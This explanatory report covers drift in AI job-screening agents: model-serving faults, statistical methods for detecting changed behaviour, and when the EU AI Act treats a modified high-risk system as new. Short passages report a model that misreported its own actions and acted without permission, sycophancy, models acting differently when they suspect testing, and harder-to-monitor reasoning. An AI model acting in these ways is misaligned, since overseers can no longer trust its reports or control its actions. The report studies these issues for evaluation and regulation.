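| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 16 September 2025, longer on Amazon's platform | Worse answers |
| Wrong server setting | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| New code for choosing words | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Likely words sometimes dropped out |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
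| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The routing fault in the first row initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. The third fault emerged in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a problem in how the system chose words. They believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

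Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still reach the right final answer. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and only opened an investigation late that month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

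The 2026 faults are more relevant to agents. Claude Code normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. To save costs, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

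The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the 3% drop only later, when they removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations.

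The lower reasoning effort was also a mistake, but it does not count as drift because Anthropic had designed and tested the effect. Its tests had shown that the agent would become slightly less capable and much faster. The company told users about the change, though many disliked it.

### Replacing the model

A replacement model can change many behaviours at once, some for the better and some for the worse. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material such as web pages) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to take destructive actions. But the overview also raises concerns about how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. A business that relies on reading an agent's reasoning could therefore find the new model harder to supervise, even if it is safer in other ways.

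Tests before release can catch such a trade-off. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled in September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new model was less inclined to give up on tasks. However, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. A screening agent with the same tendency might send rejection emails before a recruiter has approved them.

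At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress and seldom to stop a release. Afterwards it promised to let such problems block a launch, and the 2026 cancellation is consistent with that promise. Jackson (2026) welcomes the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

### Silent changes by model suppliers

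A business that builds on another company's model usually sends requests to the supplier's servers and gets text back. It cannot inspect the parameters, the serving software or the supplier's filters. Some suppliers offer dated versions of a model and promise not to retrain them, but server faults can still make the answers worse. This happened to the Claude models affected in 2025, although their names and parameters stayed the same.

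The business may not deal with the company where the fault occurs. Anthropic's routing fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, although it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. The faults in 2026 did not affect businesses that sent requests directly to Claude, but businesses that used Anthropic's ready-made software for building agents were exposed to them. Two employers could therefore have got different results from the same model in the same week.

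Rare faults matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may call the model many times in one task. Suppose the screening agent makes 20 requests per application and each request independently has a 0.8% chance of producing a bad response. About 15% of applications (1 − 0.992²⁰) would then involve at least one. If follow-up requests go to the same faulty server, as they did at Anthropic, fewer applications are affected, but each of those may involve several bad responses.

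Suppliers do not always announce the changes they know about. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and has since promised to announce even subtle updates. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines the resulting problem, in which users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. The paper gives three reasons: there may be no usable record of the change, users may be unable to get the record in time, or they may not understand it.

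Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, since users would soon stop reading notices about every change. This approach would help with a planned change of model, which may also raise the separate legal question of whether the agent needs a new assessment. It would not have helped much in August 2025, when Anthropic did not yet know what had changed.

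The best-known early attempt by outside researchers to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the drop reflected a change in the model's usual guess, not a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

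They also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had added formatting marks around its code, so the drop is weak evidence that it had become worse at programming. But the programs would still have stopped working for a business whose software ran them automatically.

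## How can drift be told apart from ordinary variation?

To establish that a higher error rate is drift, a provider has to rule out run-to-run variation and an unusually hard batch of cases. To do this, it needs a detailed record of the agent's earlier behaviour and enough new cases to compare with it.

### What a baseline records

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice on keeping such records. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to keep full logs and to note the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and every setting. The advice mainly concerns tests of models, so an agent's baseline has to cover more. For the screening agent, it might look like this:

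| Part of the baseline | What the provider records |
|---|---|
| Test cases | Each CV and job description, with the correct decision |
| Model | Exact version, serving company and settings |
| Scaffold | Versions of the instructions, tools and filters |
| Memory | A copy of the agent's notes on the day of the test |
| Runs | How many times the agent handled each CV |
| Results | Every decision and the tool requests that led to it |

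The same model can perform quite differently on different companies' servers. Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's choice of words by setting its "temperature" to zero, but its answers may still vary, for instance because of how the server groups requests.

The provider can use the copy of the notes to look for a cause by running the test cases today with the old notes and again with the current ones. If the agent does worse only with the current notes, they are the likely cause.

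A baseline also has to be large enough to capture infrequent mistakes. The index in *Agent Drift* uses a system's first 20 interactions as its baseline, but an agent with a 2% error rate has a 67% chance of making no mistakes in 20 interactions. Its baseline error rate would then be recorded as zero, and its first ordinary mistake would look like a change.

### How much an agent varies by itself

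Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure an agent's consistency by giving it each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose two screening agents each judge the same ten CVs repeatedly and make the right decision 80% of the time. The first always gets the same eight right and scores 1. The second gets each CV right in 80% of runs and scores 0.36. They are equally accurate, but the first agent's maker can study the two CVs that the agent gets wrong, while the second agent might fail on any of the ten.

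Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, reports using five runs per task. With so few runs, chance affects the score. An agent that decided by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses sometimes split four to one or five to nil. The baseline and the later test should therefore use the same number of runs.

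Rabanser and colleagues also compare the order of an agent's actions. They count the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another, then divide by the length of the longer one. If the screening agent normally searches a database, opens the CV and decides, but once skips the search, the difference is one-third. A lasting change of this kind could show up before the error rate rises.

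Repeated runs cannot replace a wide range of cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates variation between answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set of logic questions, but they answered any one table question more consistently than any one logic question. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from inconsistent answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the screening agent nearly always treats a given CV the same way, running 100 CVs 14 times each reveals little more about other applicants than running each once.

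### Two ways to compare models

A general-purpose model has too many uses for one error rate to describe it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) looked for broader measures in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They examined when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

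One approach compares capability profiles, which rate a model in four broad areas of ability according to how difficult a task it can handle. If o₁ to o₄ are the original model's ratings and a₁ to a₄ are the modified model's, two possible distances are:

L1 = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

L∞ = the largest of these four differences

If all four ratings fall by 0.2, L1 is 0.8 and L∞ (L-infinity) is 0.2. If one rating falls by 0.8 and the others stay the same, both distances are 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every change and successive changes add up unless later ones reverse earlier ones. If one update lowers the first rating by 0.2 and the next lowers the second rating by 0.2, L1 reaches 0.4 while L∞ stays at 0.2.

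The other approach compares answers question by question. It uses Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed for multiple-choice tests:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

- **A, the observed agreement:** for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. A is the average over all questions.
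- **E, the agreement expected by chance:** m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1). Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and k is the number of options in a question.

A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Scores near 1 mean they give almost the same answers, and negative scores mean they agree less often than expected by chance.

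Goel and colleagues give an example of two models answering two questions, each with two options. One model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.4. The observed agreement (A) is 0.61 and the agreement expected by chance (E) is 0.505, so CAPA, the chance-adjusted agreement, is 0.105 / 0.495, or 0.21. But comparing the first model with an exact copy of itself yields only 0.49, because the model is unsure of its answers. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has changed unless the provider also knows how the unchanged model scores against itself.

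The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose the old and new versions of the screening agent each wrongly reject 20 of the same 1,000 qualified applicants, with no overlap between the two groups of 20. Any measure based on success rates shows no change. The versions agree on 96% of applicants, but two unrelated agents with the same accuracy would agree on 96.08% by chance. CAPA is therefore about −0.02, which means the two versions are no more alike on this measure than unrelated agents would be.

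Conversely, a capability rating can change sharply while CAPA stays high. Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions rises from 90% to 93% because it now solves the 30 hardest, and its other answers stay the same. CAPA is still 0.81 if each version puts all its probability on one answer per question, but the capability rating could jump because the model can now solve harder questions.

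Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models, because a model that improves at only a few tasks has not changed broadly. The screening agent has one narrow job, so comparing its individual decisions seems more useful. Capability profiles also miss changes in what a model tends to do. For example, an agent that stops refusing harmful requests may be as capable as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave measures of such tendencies to future work.

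The study sets no threshold for either measure. Even an unchanged model answers some questions differently from one run to the next, so a regulator has to tolerate some difference. The researchers consider how much to tolerate mostly a policy choice, and they also lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch.

### How many cases a test needs

Miller (2024) argues that language model evaluations are experiments, but that the people running them have largely ignored how other sciences plan experiments. One basic step in such planning is to calculate in advance how many cases a test needs.

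Suppose the provider knows that the screening agent's baseline error rate is exactly 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. In the standard formula, these two choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.02)]²

The numerator is about 0.374. Dividing it by 0.01 and squaring the result gives a sample of 1,398 qualified applicants whose cases someone has checked. On average, the agent would wrongly reject 28 of them at the old rate and 42 at the new one. The provider would raise the alarm at 37 wrongful rejections.

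Smaller changes need far larger samples. The last column assumes an employer with 1,000 qualified applicants a year.

| Rise from 2% to | Checked cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 391 | 5 months |
| 3% | 1,398 | 17 months |
| 2.5% | 5,233 | 5 years |
| 2.1% | 123,169 | 123 years |

Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes 88 times as many cases as detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, which is ten times larger. A provider that pools data from many employers could collect those cases faster. In practice, detecting either rise takes more cases than these figures suggest, because the baseline is an estimate. If the provider measures both rates from samples, it needs about 3,000 cases from before the suspected drift and 3,000 from after it to detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

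Using the same CVs both times makes a test more sensitive. Suppose wrong rejections rise from 28 to 42 in 1,400 cases. If the two tests used different applicants, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 4.5% of the time. If they used the same applicants, the provider can see which decisions changed. Perhaps the agent now wrongly rejects 20 applicants it used to accept, and accepts 6 it used to wrongly reject. Chance alone would make 20 or more of the 26 changes new rejections only about 0.5% of the time.

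This is McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to count the tasks that an agent starts or stops solving consistently. The paper also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and can detect a drop from four successes in five runs to two. Both tests need the baseline's individual results, so a provider that kept only the 2% average couldn't run them.

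### How small changes add up

Suppose ten small changes each raise the screening agent's error rate by 0.1 percentage points. After each change, the provider checks 1,398 new cases and compares the error rate with the previous version's. Even if the provider knows the previous rate exactly, each test has only an 8% to 9% chance of raising an alarm, which is only slightly more than the 5% chance when nothing has changed.

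The agent has about a 41% chance of passing all ten tests, even though it now wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants. A single alarm would also be weak evidence of drift, because ten tests of an unchanged agent would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. If the provider instead compares the final version with the original 2% baseline, one test of the same size has an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

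The provider has to compare each new version with the baseline from the last full assessment, however many versions have followed. If it compared each version only with the previous one and ignored any rise below 0.2 points, all ten changes would pass, even if it could measure each one perfectly. The same applies to an agent whose notes grow a little every day, where any choice of "previous version" would be arbitrary.

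### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable if the provider runs it once. If the provider runs it every month on new cases, an unchanged agent has a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. Tracking many measures at once also raises the chance of a false alarm.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of tests, which allows about 0.4% per test with 12 tests a year. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, the provider would need about 2,600 checked cases per test instead of 1,398.

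Sequential tests usually need fewer cases, because the provider can check the results after each one and stop once the evidence is strong enough. A version from the 1940s, with the same error risks as the original test, needs roughly 700 to 900 cases on average to distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 3%.

For continuous monitoring, factories often use control charts, which track a process and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. One type, the cumulative sum chart, would work for the screening agent as follows:

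1. Each wrong rejection adds 40 points, and each correct decision about a qualified applicant subtracts one.
2. The total never falls below zero.
3. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a level that the provider has set in advance.

A provider can check for drift by keeping a running total that rises by 40 points for each error and falls by 1 for each correct case, but never goes below zero. The total triggers an alarm when it reaches a set level. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 cases add 800 points and subtract 980, so the total keeps returning towards zero. At 3%, they add 1,200 and subtract 970, so it climbs. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The provider also has to decide how large a change it wants to detect. With these points, the total tends to climb only once the error rate exceeds about 2.4%, so a lasting rise to 2.3% could go unnoticed for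 a long time.

### When nobody knows the right answer

These calculations assume that someone has checked each decision, which is often the hardest part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers for NIST and three workshops with researchers, companies and US government agencies. Participants said they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and had difficulty setting baselines and the thresholds that should prompt a review. They also did not agree on how often to re-evaluate a system.

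An employer seldom interviews the people its screening agent rejects, so it doesn't find out which rejections were wrong. If one applicant in ten is qualified, someone would have to review about 14,000 applications to find 1,400 qualified people. The reviewers' own mistakes could then outnumber the agent's. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 3% of the qualified applicants, or 42 people, and correctly rejects all 12,600 unqualified ones. If the reviewers mistake 1% of the unqualified applicants for qualified, they will count another 126 rejections as wrong.

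Benchmarks can contain the same kind of mistake. Princeton University's comment describes a customer-service benchmark in which some official answers were wrong, so agents that had confidently solved those tasks looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's score for judging its own chances of success improved.

Complaints are a poor substitute for checking for drift. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Rejected applicants have reason to be unhappy whether or not the agent has drifted, and most cannot tell whether it treated them differently from a similar candidate.

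A provider can monitor some things without knowing the right answers, such as who applies, how many applicants the agent rejects and which tools it uses. Suppose the employer starts recruiting abroad and the share of unusual CVs rises from 10% to 20%. The provider needs about 70 applications for an 80% chance of detecting that shift, but 1,398 checked cases for the same chance of detecting the resulting rise in errors. However, a change in applicants may be harmless, and the agent's judgement can get worse while its applicants and overall rejection rate stay the same.

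Even these simpler data can be hard to get. Rao and colleagues report that a single system's logs are often scattered across different infrastructure, and that detailed monitoring can conflict with users' privacy. In the example, the employer holds the applications, the software company knows the scaffold, and the model's supplier may be the only one that knows about a fault on its servers.

### Behaviour that the tests miss

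A large test can still miss a rare failure. If the screening agent sends an applicant's medical details to the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,400 cases has a 13% chance of including such an incident. The provider would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance. Detecting a change within a small group also takes many cases. If a tenth of qualified applicants are over fifty, the provider needs about 14,000 qualified applicants to detect a rise from 2% to 3% within that group. A test of any size will miss a behaviour it does not measure, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

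Models may also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any sign of this in a model's output, but warns that a model may recognise a test even when its output doesn't mention it. An agent with persistent memory could also store notes about the test CVs and do better on them next time. The provider can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy.

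Testing the agent on both a fixed set of cases and a set of recent applications that people have checked would help the provider interpret a change. If the agent gets worse only on the recent applications, the likely cause is a change in who applies, for example because the employer has started recruiting abroad. If it gets worse on both sets, the agent has probably changed. If it gets worse only on the fixed set, it may have lost an ability that current applications rarely require. Without the fixed set, the provider would discover that loss only when applications requiring the ability returned.

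## When does EU law treat a changed high-risk system as a new one?

Under the AI Act, a provider that has shown that its agent behaves differently must assess it again only if there has been a substantial modification, after which the law treats the system as a new one. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so a rise in wrongful rejections from 2% to 3% does not by itself determine whether a substantial modification has occurred. The test will apply to job-screening agents only from 2 December 2027, and until then no authority can show how it would apply the test to one.

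### Three questions

The definition is in Article 3(23) of the Act, which appears with the 2026 changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text. For a high-risk system already on the market or in use, it comes down to three questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification and the remaining questions don't arise.
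2. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems? If so, it is a substantial modification.
3. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is also a substantial modification, even if the answer to question 2 is no.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider does not plan to sell the modified version and the current deployer keeps using it.

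### Changes planned in advance

The exception for planned changes in Article 3(23) covers every high-risk system. Article 43(4) adds a more detailed rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are exempt if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and makes clear that the provider must have assessed the changes as well as predicted them.

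Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the documentation to include a detailed description of the predetermined changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires the provider's signed and dated test reports to cover those changes too. A general statement reserving the right to improve the product is very unlikely to meet these requirements.

An adequate entry for the screening agent might allow it to store notes on which foreign degrees match local ones, but not on what recruiters thought of earlier candidates. The provider could commit to rerunning its test cases every month and restoring the earlier notes if the agent wrongly rejected more than 2.5% of qualified applicants. It would also have to show before release that this procedure worked.

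The exception has limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, argues that changes must stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks. An agent that reached 3% would be outside the bounds in the example. (Whether a rise that nobody caused is a "change" at all is a separate problem.)

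The Act is less clear about how much detail a provider must give on planned changes to a system that does not learn, such as a scheduled new version. The detailed rule in Article 43(4) doesn't mention these systems, and the test in Article 3(23) is only whether the provider foresaw or planned the change. But point 2(f) of Annex IV is not limited to systems that learn, so a cautious provider would document these changes as thoroughly as changes to a system that does.

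Providers can therefore choose a broader initial assessment, which costs more but makes it less likely that a later update will require a new assessment. CERRE points out that this choice also affects customers, who may have to pay for a reassessment if they change something the provider left out.

### Changes that affect compliance

The Act is inconsistent about how likely an effect on compliance has to be. Article 3(23) refers to changes by which compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the stricter wording in Article 3(23) should prevail. The difference may be small in practice, because a provider often cannot know whether a change affects compliance without testing the changed system.

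Compliance is presumably "affected" when a change casts doubt on the earlier finding that the system complied. If the duty arose only once a system failed a requirement, providers would be putting systems through an assessment they were bound to fail. Even an update that lowers the overall error rate could cast such doubt, for example by making the agent more accurate for most applicants but less accurate for older ones.

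The Act sets no maximum error rate for job screening, but Annex IV requires the provider to document the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. These figures are the obvious baseline for judging later changes. An update that raises the screening agent's rate of wrongful rejections to 3% is hard to reconcile with a documented rate of 2%, but consistent with one documented as "below 4%".

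CERRE proposes that the Commission look for three effects: new functions that create or increase risks, a significant change in how well the system does its job, and a significant change in qualities such as bias, robustness or interpretability. It lists several places where such changes can originate, including the model, the scaffold, the filters and safety thresholds, and the arrangements for human oversight. If the provider of the screening agent let it send rejections without a recruiter's approval, the model would stay the same, but the provider's earlier findings on human oversight would no longer hold.

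A series of small changes is hard to classify because the definition refers to "a change" in the singular. If ten updates each raise the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, a provider could argue that no single update affected compliance. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it says the Commission should weigh this against the extra burden. The Act does not expressly require such a check.

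### Changes to the intended purpose

A purpose is more specific than a line of business, because Article 3(12) includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in it.

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system to screen job applications. The vendor assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate it. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the job.

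Recruitment and promotion are separate entries in Annex III, and CERRE considers it safe to assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. The new data and the video feature may also affect compliance. CERRE concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them. CERRE finds the law much less clear when a system's purpose expands within a single listed use.

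### The Blue Guide

Recital 128 presents the test as the established one for EU product law. Its best-known statement is in the Commission's non-binding Blue Guide. As CERRE summarises the guide, a modified product counts as new under three conditions:

- Someone has changed its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
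- Someone makes the modified product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

The AI Act keeps the substance of the first condition but drops the second. A new intended purpose is enough for the system to be treated as new, even if that purpose is no riskier than the old one. The third condition also matters less, because Article 43(4) applies even when the system stays with the same deployer.

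Under the Blue Guide's parallel test for software, updates and repairs can count as maintenance as long as they do not affect the product's compliance. This works well for a security patch with a known and narrow effect, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because training can affect behaviour it was not meant to change. For example, when OpenAI trained for one personality, talk of goblins spread to all the others.

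### Four smaller changes to a recruitment system

CERRE also describes four milder versions of the retailer example and leaves the outcome of each open. Some are easier to decide from the wording of the Act than others.

**Wider use.** The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises, with no new data or functions. Both the old and new uses are recruitment, so whether the purpose has changed probably depends on the vendor's documents. If these limit the system to entry-level shop jobs, using it to choose accountants changes the context of use. If they describe a tool for job applicants in general, the purpose is the same. However, the provider defines the intended purpose, so a retailer that ignores the vendor's instructions may be misusing the system, in breach of a deployer's duties under Article 26, without having modified its purpose.

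An HR department regularly retrains a vendor's hiring model on the last twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this and assessed the effects, the change is exempt. Otherwise, the size of the shift matters. Suppose the system still wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants overall, but the rate for applicants over fifty rises from 2% to 6%. The vendor's documented accuracy for that group would be wrong, and it would be hard to argue that compliance was unaffected. It is also debatable whether a system "continues to learn" when staff start each retraining by hand, since Recital 128 refers to automatic adaptation. A vendor that planned the retraining could avoid this argument by relying on the general exception in Article 3(23).

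**New scoring weights.** The retailer uses the vendor's settings to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same. The vendor must have foreseen that customers would use the settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. For instance, giving heavy weight to unbroken employment could disadvantage parents who took leave. The vendor could remove much of the doubt about whether the changed system counts as new by assessing a range of settings and blocking any outside it.

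**A replaced model.** The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. If the vendor had not planned for this, it looks like the clearest substantial modification of the four. CERRE leaves open whether the exception for continued learning could apply, but a vendor that installs a different model is not letting the old one adapt automatically. The vendor would have a better case under the general exception if its initial assessment had set out the tests that any replacement must pass. Even then, Annex IV calls for test reports on predetermined changes, and the vendor cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Act does not settle whether a plan to test a future model is enough.

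### When a customer becomes the provider

In CERRE's main example the retailer made the changes, so the retailer would have to deal with the consequences. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
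- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The retailer would then owe all the duties of a provider, including the new conformity assessment. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that specific system, though presumably it would still be the provider of the unmodified copies that other customers use. If the vendor, rather than the retailer, replaces the model, the vendor remains the provider and must see that the new assessment is done.

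An employer is poorly equipped to take over the provider's role, as it may have no test cases and no access to the model. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate by handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, which makes sense mainly for products that were not high-risk to begin with. CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about a modification, so the original provider might not learn that it has been replaced.

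The third situation is especially relevant to agents built on general-purpose systems. A company that connects a general chatbot to a batch of CVs and has it return a ranked shortlist has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider. CERRE is less sure whether the same applies when HR staff rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. If it did, many ordinary chatbot users would become providers of high-risk systems.

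An agent could also take up a high-risk task that nobody gave it. For example, a general office agent asked to "sort out the hiring backlog" might decide to score the applicants. CERRE considers Article 25 ill-suited to this because it was written on the assumption that a person or company has changed the system's purpose.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider of the screening agent could use this agreement to demand notice of changes to the model. The agreement would help little with faults the supplier has not noticed, such as those in Anthropic's servers in August 2025.

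### What a new assessment involves

Most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own products.

| System | Who carries out the assessment | Longest validity of an outside body's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Job screening, education, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | The provider | No certificate |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | Four years |
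| Regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | Five years |

A notified body is an independent organisation that the authorities have approved to assess products. Recital 43 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that notified bodies assess. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses, including recruitment.

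A provider that assesses its own system follows Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets them too. It then checks that the design process and post-release monitoring match the documentation. For the screening agent, this would mean updating the documentation to describe the modified agent, adding new test results and checking them against each requirement.

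The provider of the screening agent also decides whether a change is substantial. A market surveillance authority may disagree later, but nobody independent has to review that decision before the update goes live. The rules are stricter where a notified body has issued a certificate. The provider must tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and about any such change it discovers after the fact. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

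Certificates also expire, and extending one requires a reassessment even if the system is unchanged. The Act sets no expiry date for providers' own assessments of their systems. A screening agent that never undergoes a substantial modification could therefore stay on the market indefinitely based on its first assessment, though the provider must keep monitoring it.

According to CERRE, the Blue Guide allows a manufacturer doing a new assessment to reuse tests and documents for aspects of the product that the modification does not affect. If the retailer changes only the shortlist cut-off, it should be able to keep the earlier cybersecurity tests but would need new figures on who reaches the shortlist. With a new model, the provider could reuse much less, because it would need evidence that a behaviour had stayed the same before relying on old tests of it.

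### Linked systems and trial releases

The test compares each system with its own initial assessment, which causes difficulties when systems depend on each other. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The third monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold.

The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, as its documented plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system's vendor tested it with the old scores, and the new ones mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it. CERRE asks which system, if any, has been substantially modified and who should be responsible, and finds no clear answer in the Act.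 The same could happen to a screening agent that relies on another company's tool to score language tests.

Providers often test an update by releasing it to a small share of users and comparing the results. Suppose the provider of the screening agent tries an update on one application in twenty. CERRE notes that this might count as research on a future version, or as use of a modified high-risk system that needs a new assessment before the trial. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by an authority and the informed consent of the people involved. A provider that quietly tests updates on job applicants could not easily meet the consent requirement.

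### Systems sold before the deadline

The amended Article 111(2) exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, a provider needs to have lawfully marketed only one unit before the deadline. If the provider of the screening agent sells its first copy in November 2027, it can sell the same version to a hundred more private employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, while a nearly identical agent first sold a month later would have to pass one.

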